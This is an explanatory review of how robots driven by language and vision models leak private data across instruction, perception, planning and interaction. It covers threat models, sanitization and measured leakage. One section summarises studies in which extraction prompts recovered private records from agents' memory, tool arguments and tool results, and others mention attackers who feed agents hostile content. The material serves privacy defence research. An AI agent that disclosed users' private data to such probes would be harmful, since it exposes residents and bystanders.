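# How Robots Driven by Language Models Leak Private Information Across Instruction, Perception, Planning and Interaction

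## How a robot driven by a language model handles private data

An embodied agent is a robot or other physical machine that uses a large AI model to make some or all of its decisions. The model may be a large language model (LLM), which works with text, a vision-language model (VLM), which also takes in images, or a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and a command directly into movements. Before robots used these models, factory arms repeated fixed paths, and later machines navigated with geometric maps of their surroundings. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of embodied agents, that the robots using geometric maps had no grasp of meaning. A bed, for example, appeared on the map only as an obstacle.

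An embodied agent can act on a loosely worded request from someone who has never programmed a robot. To do so, it has to work out what the person wants, what is in the room and which object the person means, and each step produces data about the people who live there. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists images, audio, depth maps, trajectories, household layouts and interaction histories among the data these machines collect, and warns that such data may reveal identities, medical conditions and habits.

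*Position* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of an embodied agent into four stages. In the instruction stage, the robot receives and interprets a command. In perception, it senses and maps its surroundings. In planning, it decides on steps and a route. In interaction, it carries out the plan among people and may talk to them.

### One errand through the four stages

Suppose a person who takes medicine for a tremor says to a household robot, "Fetch my tablets from the bedroom." The robot records the sentence and turns it into text. It drives down the hall with its cameras running, updates its map and searches the bedroom for something that fits the word "tablets". The word could also mean tablet computers, so a planning model may need to know that the speaker takes medicine. The model breaks the errand into steps, and other software works out a path and a grasp. The robot then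 returns, holds out the packet until the person has hold of it, and perhaps speaks.

Companies have already demonstrated simpler errands of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows a Google planning model directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a popcorn snack on command. However, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users in the model card not to use the model for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare. The tablets errand is therefore an illustration rather than a use that any company advertises.

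The table shows how a robot that relies on a planning model in the cloud might handle the errand. Manufacturers divide the work between robot and cloud in different ways, and this is one plausible division.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the robot usually computes itself | What may go to a cloud model | What the robot or a service may store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The spoken request, with any background voices | A transcript and a goal: tablets, bedroom | Sound capture, sometimes speech recognition | Audio or transcript | Audio and transcript |
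| Perception | Camera images, depth readings, the robot's position | A map and a list of objects with their locations | Mapping, localisation, obstacle detection, often object recognition | Images or video, or the map and object list | Images, depth, map, object list |
| Planning | The goal, the observations so far, notes from earlier errands | Reasoning text, a list of steps, a trajectory | The path through the rooms and the motion of the arm | The prompt, with whatever request and scene data it contains | Prompt, reasoning text, plan, trajectory |
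| Interaction | The plan and live sensor readings | Movement, the handover, speech | Motor control and collision avoidance | Video for checking progress, conversation text | Speech, movement, execution trace |

An execution trace is the stored record of what the robot planned, did and sensed during a task. An export is any data that leave the robot's protected local software. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) places the boundary of that software directly after perception, so planners, cloud services, logs, debugging tools and training pipelines are all outside it. A log file that a technician can open is therefore an export, even if it never leaves the house.

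Robots send data to remote servers in large part because their onboard computers are short of memory, speed and battery power. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a measurement study of mobile robots that handle objects, found that a Jetson Orin, a common robot computer, could not fit the full set of models in its 32 GB of memory. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a robot's own chip with servers reached over Wi-Fi and found that the best server cut the delay by a factor of up to about three, including network time. It also cites earlier work in which running the models on board shortened battery life and operating time by up to about 45%.

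These serving figures are for factories and may not apply to homes. *ROSA* (2026), which also concerns factories, describes an onboard chip or a dedicated server for each robot as the usual set-up. A factory can keep the server in its own building, but few households have such a machine, so their robots' data is more likely to go to a company's cloud.

Not all of a robot's data has to leave the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a family of models that includes a VLA small enough to run on the robot. Developers can access the family's planner through an online interface. The planner takes text, images, video and audio as input and produces text, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* documentation. A robot that used both models could run its motor control locally and still send video of the bedroom to Google for planning.

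Some of the data a robot sends out serves the manufacturer rather than the robot's task. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, Spot sends the company performance metrics that include how far the robot has walked, how often it has fallen, and how many waypoints its maps contain and how these connect. The metrics exclude images, audio and detailed point clouds (dense three-dimensional measurements of surfaces), which the company receives only if the user expressly chooses to send them. Customers can switch the metrics off on Enterprise robots but not on the Explorer version.

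### The pipeline in notation

Gong and colleagues write the pipeline as a chain of functions. Let $s_t$ be the state of the surroundings at time $t$ and $u$ the instruction. Then

$$o_t = \mathcal{P}(s_t), \qquad p_t = \mathcal{G}(u, o_{\leq t}), \qquad a_t = \Pi(o_{\leq t}, p_t).$$

The perception module $\mathcal{P}$ produces an observation $o_t$ of the surroundings, such as an image or a list of objects. The planning module $\mathcal{G}$, often an LLM or VLM, takes the instruction and every observation up to time $t$, written $o_{\leq t}$, and produces a plan $p_t$. So a plan for the bedroom can draw on something the camera recorded in the hall. The policy module $\Pi$ takes the observations and the plan and produces an action $a_t$. Two more modules convert the action into motor commands and execute them.

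In the errand, $u$ is the sentence about the tablets, and $p_t$ might be "go to the bedside table". The policy module spans planning and interaction. The table lists the trajectory under planning and the resulting movement under interaction.

The instruction $u$ appears in only one of the three equations, but it affects the rest of the loop. The plan depends on $u$, the action depends on the plan, and the action determines where the camera points next. If the robot deletes the transcript after the errand, it still has the video of the bedside table, the route and the grasp, all of which resulted from what the person said.

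### When one model plans and acts

The equations describe a modular design, in which separate components pass intermediate results to each other. If those results are an object list or a written plan, an engineer can read them. The engineer can delete "tablets" from the list before the planner receives it, or search a plan for "bedroom".

A VLA model removes most of these handover points. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting failures in VLA-driven robots, contrasts the conventional separation of perception, planning and control with a learned mapping that runs directly from observations to actions. Gong and colleagues treat a VLA as one model that spans the planning and policy modules. With $V$ for that model, the last two equations collapse into one:

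$$a_t = V(u, o_{\leq t}).$$

*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the usual way to build a model that has no explicit plan $p_t$. A vision-language backbone encodes the scene and the instruction, and an attached "action head" converts that encoding into motor commands. The robot's abilities are stored in the model's numerical weights, not in a program that someone could inspect. The model still performs the functions of all four stages, since it must interpret "tablets", find the packet and reach for it. But an auditor who examines the computation between the image and the movement finds arrays of numbers, with nothing to mark where recognition ends and planning begins. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on an industrial UR5 arm, makes the milder claim that the decision process is less transparent than in modular systems.

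A pure VLA produces no object list or plan, which reduces the amount of readable text that could end up in a log. But engineers also have nowhere to put a filter between the stages, and no direct way to check whether a private detail in the request affected the movement.

Many current systems are mixed. Nvidia's GR00T N1, which *Weights or Skills?* also covers, pairs a slow vision-language reasoner with a fast action model, and Google's planner passes motor execution to a VLA. Gong and colleagues note that some VLA models write out a plan or their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. These designs restore a readable boundary and produce text that someone can store.

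### What counts as a leak

A robot leaks private information when somebody learns a private fact from its data or behaviour without a proper claim to that fact. Most of this literature judges whether a claim is proper by contextual integrity, a theory developed by the information ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the theory to embodied agents and list what a norm has to specify: the person the data are about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", or the condition under which the information may pass. A robot that tells a visiting nurse which tablets it fetched follows the norms of care, but it breaks them if it tells a dinner guest the same thing.

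Direct disclosure is a private fact stated outright in an export. In the errand, the prompt to the cloud planner might include the line "the user takes medicine for a tremor" to clarify what "tablets" means.

Residual inference occurs when someone can still work out a private fact from an export after the explicit mention has been removed. Xu and Ayday base their study of household robots on the distinction between explicit mention and residual inference. Suppose the robot's software replaces the label "tablets" with "object 14". The map may still show object 14 as a flat box a few centimetres long, on a bedside table next to a glass and a weekly pill organiser, so someone could still infer that it contains tablets.

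*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) defines compositional leakage, for groups of cooperating software agents, as sensitive information that emerges only when someone combines outputs that are innocuous on their own. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) classify a disclosure as inference if one response reveals an unseen attribute, and as composition if it takes two or more responses. The errand could produce a case of composition. The transcript mentions tablets, which millions of people take. The object list from the kitchen includes a cup with two handles and a lid, which could belong to a child. The execution trace records three attempts at the handover, but the robot may have been clumsy. Someone who holds all three records has good grounds to suspect a tremor.

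Both of those definitions come from research on software agents, which query databases and exchange messages but have no cameras or limbs. Fan and colleagues apply the idea to robots and call leakage "compositional across stages". In their example, a robot anonymises faces during perception, but someone could still infer Parkinson's disease from its planning logs, which record the frequent, precise movements needed to retrieve anti-tremor medication. The case is hypothetical, and the inference could be wrong because people also take such medicine for other conditions, though a wrong guess about someone's health can also do harm.

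Zhang and colleagues claim that the harm begins when an agent forms and keeps a private conclusion about its user, before any outsider has learned it. In their hypothetical example, an agent notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen and concludes that the user has diabetes. This is a weak example of harmless clues adding up, because the insulin pen nearly gives the answer by itself. A robot with a long memory can hold many such conclusions that nobody asked it to draw.

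### How a robot differs from a chatbot

As Lahjouji and Colaco describe it, an interaction with an early chatbot ended once the model answered the user's question. A developer could protect privacy at a single point by filtering the answer. That is no longer enough for software agents, which search private files, pass data to other programs and remember earlier sessions. Robots have the same privacy problems, as well as others that come from having a body.

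Unlike a chatbot, which works from what its user decides to type or upload, a robot chooses where to look, and it cannot know in advance which views it will need. Fan and colleagues describe a robot that scans an entire bedroom to find one object and exposes personal items unrelated to the task. Someone who asks a robot to fetch tablets has agreed to the errand, but hardly to every frame of video it records of an open wardrobe.

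The robot also records people who gave it no command, such as a partner asleep in the bed, a visiting grandchild or a carer in the hall. They may not know that a planner in a data centre is receiving the video. The robot must detect bystanders to operate safely, so preventing it from seeing them is not a simple remedy. Hansen and Xu report that Google's planner halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear. The planner also uses continuous video to track a task's progress, so the recording can last for the whole task.

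A robot's map and execution trace also record space and behaviour. Unlike a chat log, which holds mostly what a person chose to write, they include things that nobody put into words, such as where the tablets are, which rooms people use at night and how long a hand took to close around a packet. Feng and colleagues observe that the same image may be harmless in a warehouse and highly sensitive in a hospital room or a private home. It also matters who sees it, whether a cloud provider, an employee with access to the logs or a neighbour watching through the window.

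## Who can observe the robot's data, and what each observer sees

Fan and colleagues consider three observers of a robot's data: a cloud or service provider that processes the robot's requests, someone who obtains stored records later, and an outsider who watches the robot at work. Security researchers call such observers adversaries, even if they mean no harm, and call a description of their assumed powers a threat model. Fan and colleagues describe each adversary in only a phrase or two, so details such as what the adversary already knows have to come from other studies or from how these systems run.

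### The provider that follows the rules

An honest-but-curious provider is a cloud service that runs the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. Fan and colleagues assume it can access uploaded queries, intermediate representations and the outputs of remote models. In the tablets errand, these are the prompt, any scene data sent with it, and the returned plan. The provider can therefore observe the instruction and planning stages. It can also observe perception if the robot uploads images, and interaction if the robot streams video of its progress. It does not see data that stays on the robot, such as motor commands.

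The provider probably also has the customer's name and address. Xu and Ayday assume that the provider knows the format of the export, the task it serves and how the robot's software simplified the data. This assumption is cautious but sensible, because a service must understand an export's format to use it.

The term comes from cryptography, where several parties may want to compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a draft text on the subject, calls the same adversary "semi-honest", defining it as a party that follows the protocol but keeps a record of its intermediate computations. The text uses this model partly as a step in designing stronger protocols. A designer first builds a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties, then converts it into one that forces every party to behave that way. The text also argues that the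 model is realistic, since altering a program inside complex software can be harder than copying the data that pass through it.

Under its definition, a protocol is private if a semi-honest party learns essentially nothing from taking part beyond what it could work out from its own input and output. A planner that sends a robot to the bedroom necessarily has that destination, so only information beyond it counts as a leak.

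In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown apply the honest-but-curious model to energy companies that read smart meters. The usual alternative, the Dolev-Yao attacker, can eavesdrop on communication channels and forge messages. Paverd and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic for an energy supplier, which is constrained by regulators, auditors and concern for its reputation. The supplier may still study the meter readings it legitimately receives.

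### Where the label fits a company badly

A robot company resembles the energy supplier in some ways, but the semi-honest model leaves out much of what companies do with data, including how long they keep it. A promise to delete recordings after thirty days has no effect in the model, where the semi-honest party keeps everything it receives, but it matters a great deal in practice because stored data can reach other people. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025), which concerns cloud chatbots, lists employees and contractors, hackers, and government agencies or other third parties that can obtain data through legal orders without the user's knowledge. A human reviewer may recognise a bedroom or a face that the company's software did not.

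The honest-but-curious model also does not account for changes of purpose. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which studies the data that software agents pass to outside tools, counts a tool operator as honest-but-curious even if it logs those data for profiling, resale or surveillance. Such an operator has followed the protocol but still broken the norms of contextual integrity if a request for tablets ends up in an advertising profile. Lahjouji and Colaco treat use for the wrong purpose as a violation even when nothing leaks in the technical sense.

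A more basic problem is that the company writes the protocol. The party in the cryptographic model runs a program that everyone agreed on beforehand, but a robot manufacturer can issue an update that uploads more images and then follow the new rules exactly.

"The provider" may also be several companies. Gong and colleagues list model providers, robot manufacturers, platform operators, system integrators, cloud services and deployers among the parties behind one robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses an architecture in which the cloud model can call an outside service while processing a request.

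The honest-but-curious provider is still useful as a minimum test, because a design that leaks data to a provider that follows every rule will also leak it to one that doesn't.

### Insiders, intruders and encryption

The second adversary reads the records after the event. Fan and colleagues include both compromised storage systems and insiders with offline access to logs, maps, trajectories or execution traces. This adversary can see data from all four stages, but only if it was stored. If the robot never stores audio, someone who copies the logs gets none. An insider can, however, compare a year of errands without anyone in the house noticing.

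This adversary's prior knowledge varies. A support engineer may understand the log format and have access to the customer's file, while an intruder may know nothing about the household. Offline access does not let either of them control the robot. Someone who can also send it commands is an active attacker.

Encryption in transit, such as the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, hides data from people who tap the connection, but not from the provider or the insider. The provider is at the other end of the connection, and an ordinary cloud model needs the decrypted prompt to process it. The insider reads the log, which the service writes after decryption. According to research on cloud-based object detection cited by Gong and colleagues, a robot's images may expose more of a scene than detection requires, even over an encrypted link.

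Encryption may not cover the whole connection either. *ToolMinimize* includes observers at corporate proxies and gateways that decrypt the traffic. Encrypting stored files helps against a thief who copies the disk, but not against an employee who has the key. Hiding data from the machine's operator requires other measures, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor.

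### Outside and over-privileged observers

Fan and colleagues' third adversary may have no direct access to raw sensor data but can infer sensitive facts from behaviour, timing or spatial traces. A neighbour might see the robot through a window or hear its motors, and might know the household well without reading any files. A building manager might have a dashboard that shows every robot's location, which is more access than the job needs. Both mostly see the interaction stage, though they may be able to infer the plan or request behind a movement. Encryption is only a partial defence because it leaves the size and timing of the robot's network traffic visible.

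Fan and colleagues do not specify whether the outsider may interfere. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, the attacker runs a website and records which pages an agent requests, in what order and when. The attacker does not know the user's question and cannot see traffic to other sites, but can plant the link that leads the agent to the site. A visitor could interfere with a robot in a similar way by moving a pill organiser to see whether the robot looks for it.

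### People the three types cover poorly

Another member of the household is hard to classify as an observer. A relative knows everyone's routines, may have the robot's app, and can ask the robot what it fetched last night. Lahjouji and Colaco note that information an agent saves in one session can surface in a different user's session. In a family that shares one robot, this could happen without an attack.

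A human operator who takes control of the robot remotely sees live video and decides where the camera points. Early work on robot privacy, which Xu and Ayday review, tried to filter the images these operators saw. Like the cloud provider, the operator receives data for a legitimate task, but no protocol determines what the operator notices in the video, such as items on a desk.

Someone who receives a trained model may learn private information from it without seeing a prompt, an image or a log. Feng and colleagues warn that models trained in homes can leak information through their parameters, gradients (the numerical updates that training produces), memories or outputs. For example, Gong and colleagues describe research in which anyone with access to a robot policy tuned to one user could run it and infer that user's preferences from the robot's behaviour.

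Two observers may also pool their data. *Lightweight and Secure Two-Party Range Queries over Outsourced Encrypted Databases* (2014) acknowledges that designs based on the semi-honest model implicitly assume that cloud providers do not collude. It defends the assumption by arguing that collusion would damage the reputations and revenue of companies such as Google and Amazon. That is a reasonable argument against secret collusion, but companies can also share data openly under a contract, or one can buy the other. *ToolMinimize* treats an aggregator that combines data from several tools as a separate adversary.

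Cryptographers have a stricter standard for this case. *On the Structure of the Privacy Hierarchy* calls a protocol $t$-private if no coalition of up to $t$ parties learns anything additional from running it. A guarantee for $t = 1$ covers what the planning provider and the log store each learn separately, but not what they could learn together.

Active attackers break the rules. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) distinguishes malicious adversaries, who may deviate from the protocol in any way, from covert ones, who can also cheat but face a risk of detection that designers assume will deter them. Nagaraja and colleagues, whose main concern is unsafe movement, include attackers who alter wireless traffic, outside services that return hostile content, and a person who inserts hardware between the robot's camera and its computer. Such attackers can make a robot produce data it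 otherwise would not. Lahjouji and Colaco therefore warn that a control that works against a curious provider may fail against a compromised agent.

### An observer as a set of readable outputs

These cases are easier to compare if an observer is defined by what it can read. Let $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}$ be everything the pipeline produces during an errand, from the transcript to the visible movement. Observer $A$ can read a subset $S_A \subseteq Y$ and starts with prior knowledge $K_A$. The system keeps a private fact $X$ from $A$ if

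$$\Pr(X \mid K_A, S_A) = \Pr(X \mid K_A).$$

This equality means that reading the outputs does not change how likely $A$ should think $X$ is. A working robot can't be expected to meet it exactly, so what matters in practice is how far apart the two sides are. Paverd and colleagues similarly describe an adversary's view as its initial information, the messages it receives and the deductions it makes. The view grows with every message, so the adversary may be able to infer a fact after fifty errands that it could not infer after one.

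A system that is private against an observer who reads some set of outputs is also private against an observer with the same prior knowledge who reads only a subset of them, but not necessarily against one who reads more. If two observers who read $S_A$ and $S_B$ pool their data, they can read $S_A \cup S_B$, and a system that is private against each of them may not be private against the pair. Covering someone who receives a trained model requires adding the model's parameters to $Y$. Covering an active attacker requires a further extension, because the attacker changes the outputs as well as reading them.

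In one version of the tablets errand, the robot recognises speech and objects on board, replaces "tablets" with "object 14", and sends the cloud planner only object numbers and room names. The manufacturer stores the logs.

| Output | Planning provider | Insider with log access | Neighbour at the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with the word "tablets" | No | Yes | No |
| Object list with labels and locations | No | Yes | No |
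| Prompt: bring object 14 from the bedroom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan returned by the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Execution trace with three handover attempts | No | Yes | No |
| Visible movement at ten at night | No | No | Yes |

Let $X$ be the fact that the resident has a tremor. The provider learns almost nothing about $X$ from an anonymous object and a bedroom. The insider sees the word "tablets" and the three handover attempts, which together suggest a tremor. So the system keeps $X$ nearly private from an observer with the provider's subset of the data, but not from one with the insider's.

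What each observer learns depends on the robot's design. If the manufacturer deletes the logs after each errand, the insider has nothing to read. If the robot streams video so that the planner can check its progress, the provider sees the packet and the failed handovers. It also depends on the fact $X$. If $X$ is that somebody is at home tonight, the neighbour learns it from the window and the provider can infer it from the time of the request. An insider who reads the log next week learns it too late to plan a burglary.

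*AgentLeak* (2026) measured the same effect in software agents, using 4,979 execution traces from systems in which several agents cooperate. In 41.7% of the traces, the final output passed every privacy check while messages between agents or writes to memory exposed sensitive data, so an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed these leaks.

### Leakage measured by channel

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat private data as leaked when an attacker can recover it from the agent's observable output. They argue that using the data internally is not in itself a leak. For each attack attempt $j$, they compare $U_j$, the private items the agent selected for its task, with $V_j$, the items the attacker recovered. They measure the share of attempts that recovered anything ($V_j$ is not empty) and the share that recovered everything the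 agent had selected ($U_j \subseteq V_j$).

The study tested two agents with memory, one that answers questions from stored documents and one that calls an outside tool. The tool agent could leak data through the arguments it passed to the tool or through the tool's result, which the agent repeated to the attacker. Each set-up received 30 attack queries in each of five runs, with five commercial models, all older than today's strongest. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the models.

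| Channel | Attempts that recovered anything | Attempts that recovered everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| Output of agents with memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on stored documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool-call arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Repeated tool results | 37–100% | 36–100% |

In the medical-records agent, 30 queries extracted 55 of 200 records. These were all the records the agent had looked up, so the 100% for memory does not mean the attacker extracted the whole store. Document retrieval leaked often but rarely completely. Results for the two tool channels depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek was at or near 100% on both, while three of the other models stayed at 40% or below.

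Huang and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed sensitive information. The automatic scoring, which looked for exact matches, had missed 12 of those.

The high rates came from prompts that tried to extract data. When Huang and colleagues removed the extraction cues from the prompts for the tool agent, the share of attempts that recovered anything fell to zero in five of the ten combinations of model and channel, and to at most 6.7% in the others. The attacker in this study can only type ordinary inputs and cannot read internal logs, roughly like a relative or visitor who questions a household robot. The results do not measure how much a cloud provider or an insider would learn, since both receive prompts or logs directly. Huang and colleagues did not test logs, traces or human-review interfaces, and their document and tool tests used stores of only five items.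 Applying the percentages to robots would be a guess, but the method of testing each visible channel separately should work for them too.

### What a design has to protect

Fan and colleagues name several privacy protections that a robot should provide. Identity protection prevents an observer from learning who is present. Resistance to attribute inference prevents the observer from inferring facts about those people, such as an illness or a daily routine. Preventing contextual reconstruction stops anyone from using the remaining data to rebuild the scene, such as the layout and contents of a bedroom. Bounded retention limits how long records are kept.

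How strictly these apply depends on the setting, which Fan and colleagues grade from L1 (public) to L4 (restricted). In a park, the robot may keep its execution logs, including sensor data, for debugging. In a private office, it encrypts the logs and keeps them only for the session. In a bathroom, it works in temporary memory, which it wipes when the task ends. The strictest level adds containment, which keeps sensitive processing on the robot and restricts what its sensors capture. The paper's experiments measure how well robots navigate under such restrictions, not whether any of the three adversaries learns less.

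Fan and colleagues' list omits linkability, which is how reliably someone can match two exports to the same home or person. Xu and Ayday measure a form of it by slightly altering an exported map and testing whether an attacker can match it to the original. Matching an altered copy is easier than recognising a home from two separate visits, and they did not test repeated exports or exports that an attacker reads together. Linkability matters most when observers pool data, because they first have to establish that their records concern the same household. Paverd and colleagues point out that a real system may add an identifier that is not in the written protocol, such as a network address. Two companies could then use that identifier to match their records without analysing the maps.

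## What instructions reveal

A spoken command passes through several programs before any model plans a task. On a typical voice assistant, a small wake-word detector runs on the device and compares incoming sound with a trigger phrase, such as the robot's name. The detector processes everything within earshot but normally keeps only the last few seconds. When it finds a match, the device records until the speaker pauses. If the match is false, the device records speech not meant for it. A speech-recognition model, on the device or on a server, then turns the recording into text. Some systems skip the text and pass the sound straight to an audio language model.

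The software then assembles a prompt, adding context because a planner that knows nothing about the home can do little with "Fetch my tablets from the bedroom". *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that assistants that control lights and appliances typically send a cloud model the command, a profile of the user and the current state of the home's devices. One of these assistants, SAGE, also stores past conversations and summarises them into the profile. For the tablets errand, the software might add several hundred words about the resident to the six-word command.

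Finally, the software sends the prompt to a model on the device or in the cloud. Keeping the prompt at home lowers the quality of the response. Huang, Shen and colleagues gave the same vague command to GPT-4 and to Llama 3 8B, which can run on a home server. Llama used only the lights and the music player, while GPT-4 found many more of the relevant devices. Training the small model on data made for this task improved it considerably, but it still did worse than GPT-4. Both models are old, and a current small model would probably do better.

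### What a command gives away

An instruction can reveal a private fact directly, as in "fetch my tremor tablets", or imply one. "Move my bed downstairs" suggests that someone can no longer manage the stairs, "water the plants until Sunday" suggests that the house is empty, and "put his things in the spare room" suggests that a couple has fallen out. A filter that looks for names, numbers and medical terms would miss all three implied facts.

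A recording also reveals things about the speaker that the words do not. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 audio language models to infer eight traits from more than 22,000 real voice clips. The open-source models averaged 93% accuracy on gender. Other traits were much harder to infer. No model exceeded 50% on health status, and the open-source average for income was 26%, although one model reached 61%. Accuracy fell sharply when the models received only transcripts, so the information was in the voice. Some commercial models refused certain questions, and GPT-4o-Audio refused every one about weight. These refusals do little to stop a provider, which can run any classifier on the recordings.

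Traits like these can narrow down who is speaking. With several recordings per speaker, the classifiers in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) got gender right 99% of the time, accent 75% and profession 60%. The errors did not reliably protect speakers, since the guessed profiles put more of them in groups of fewer than five matching people than the true profiles did.

The microphone also picks up other people. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could answer questions about the main speaker without revealing background speech, and found substantial leakage even in models that understood audio well. A model given extra training scored 47 percentage points higher on the bystander questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without it. But this training only teaches the model not to repeat what it heard, so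 if the model runs in the cloud, the provider still has the recording.

A robot can avoid sending anyone's voice by transcribing the command on board and deleting the audio, though the transcript may still include a bystander's words. Sending an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the sound, protects privacy less. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) found that embeddings designed for general sound recognition let an attacker identify speakers and infer their gender. Leakage varied widely between embedding models.

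### "Fetch object A from location B"

Once the command is text, the usual protection is to replace the sensitive words. Fan and colleagues propose that a robot in a private office replace the names of medicines with abstract object classes before a command leaves the robot, and that a robot in a bathroom process the whole command inside its own trusted execution environment. *P2Skill* (2026) has a local model replace names with roles or types, such as "my manager" or "the clinic", and restore the details when the answer comes back. In one failure, the software did not recognise a name as sensitive, and in another, the paraphrase kept the last four digits of a card number.

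Suppose the software makes no such mistakes, and "Fetch the tablets from the bedroom" becomes "Fetch object A from location B". An honest-but-curious provider might receive the following over one week (the log is invented):

| When | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Monday, 8:02 | Fetch object A from location B |
| Monday, 20:05 | Fetch object A from location B |
| Tuesday, 8:00 | Fetch object A from location B |
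| Tuesday, 10:30 | Make the bed, then dust location B |
| Tuesday, 20:04 | Fetch object A from location B |
| Wednesday to Saturday | Nothing |
| Sunday, 8:03 | Fetch object A from location B |

Someone asks for the same object every twelve hours. The dusting request contains nothing sensitive, so a sanitizer would pass it, but it shows that location B is beside the bed. Medicine is therefore a good guess for the object, though reading glasses would also fit. The four days without instructions suggest that the resident was away, perhaps in hospital.

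If the software issued new placeholders for every request, the provider could no longer count how often the robot fetches object A or connect the dusting with the tablets. The provider would still see when the requests arrive, and the robot would need its own private list to track which object is which.

In this example, the robot must work out which object the resident means and where it is before it can write "object A" and "location B". That is most of the reason for consulting a large model, and the robot could probably run the remaining fetch routine without help. Placeholders therefore work best on commands for which the robot has little need of a cloud model.

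### What attackers infer from sanitized prompts

Several studies from 2026 measure what survives sanitization, though none of them uses commands to a robot.

Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, attacked prompts from which various tools had removed private details. After simple pattern matching, the attacker recovered the exact hidden value in about 9% of cases but inferred its type or meaning in 70%. Their own method lowered these figures to about 5% and 35%. It splits a prompt into phrases and chooses a set $S$ of phrases to hide by approximately maximising

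$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in S} P_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\substack{(i,j):\; i \in S \\ \text{or } j \in S}} I_{ij}.$$

$P_i$ measures how much phrase $i$ reveals. It is high if the phrase matches a known pattern, such as an address, or if masking it makes a sensitive trait harder for a local classifier to detect. In a command about tablets, "before breakfast" matches no pattern, but hiding it might weaken the evidence that the command involves a medicine. $I_{ij}$ measures how much linked phrases $i$ and $j$ clarify each other, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the method gives to losing that link.

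When Gu and colleagues removed the second sum, so that the method accounted only for privacy, attackers inferred the attribute in 24% of cases instead of 35%. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical questions fell from an already poor 24.8% to 11.7%.

Text can also reveal a person's identity after it has been anonymized. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymization tools on synthetic texts based on US census records. It counted a person as re-identified if an attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough traits to narrow the match to fewer than five people. The average risk of re-identification was 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they were written in unusual ways. Most tools did not address traits that the text only implied. One robot command contains far less detail than these texts, but a month of commands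 under one account may contain more.

### Asking a larger model without telling it everything

A small local model can also write a reduced prompt, send it to a larger cloud model and fit the answer to the original request. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) report in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* that PAPILLON, an early system of this kind, kept answer quality on 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private details. In their own tests, they tuned the prompts of six small models to reward good answers and anonymity, which they measured by estimating how many people share the traits left in the query. With the tuned prompts, the models leaked between 11% and 67% of the private details. Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind the 7.5% figure, leaked 36%. The tuning did not reward low leakage directly, and the anonymity score was a poor substitute for it.

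Even a prompt with no private details shows what the user is trying to do. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several protections on 100 tasks by having a cloud model guess each task's setting (such as a hospital shortage) and operation (such as dividing up scarce supplies). The results cover three local models and use the cloud model's first guesses. One protection, which Huang, Shen and colleagues developed for householders who agree to consult the cloud, hides the real request among decoys. The new method, PriCon, rewrites the task as a different problem with a matching mathematical structure. For example, a request to share medical supplies among hospitals becomes a question about routes through a computer network, and the local device uses a private table to translate the answer back.

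| Protection | Setting guessed | Operation guessed | Rounds with the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–98% | 95–99% | 1 |
| Sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 8–9 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 36–40 |
| Setting and operation rewritten | 0% | 0% | about 7 |

Removing the values made almost no difference. The rewriting worked extremely well, but it was tested on tasks such as budgets, logic puzzles and code, where the structure can be separated from the context. Every method solved every task, so the benchmark can't show which methods reduce usefulness. A robot would also have to wait through seven exchanges, and it often needs help with images, which PriCon does not handle.

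### Turning an image and a question into text

Many commands make sense only with a picture, such as "What is this?" or "Bring me that one". In *ReVision*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model that runs on the device and uses the picture to rewrite the request as text, so the image never has to leave the device. If someone looks at a book cover and asks "Who wrote this?", the model should produce a question that includes the book's title.

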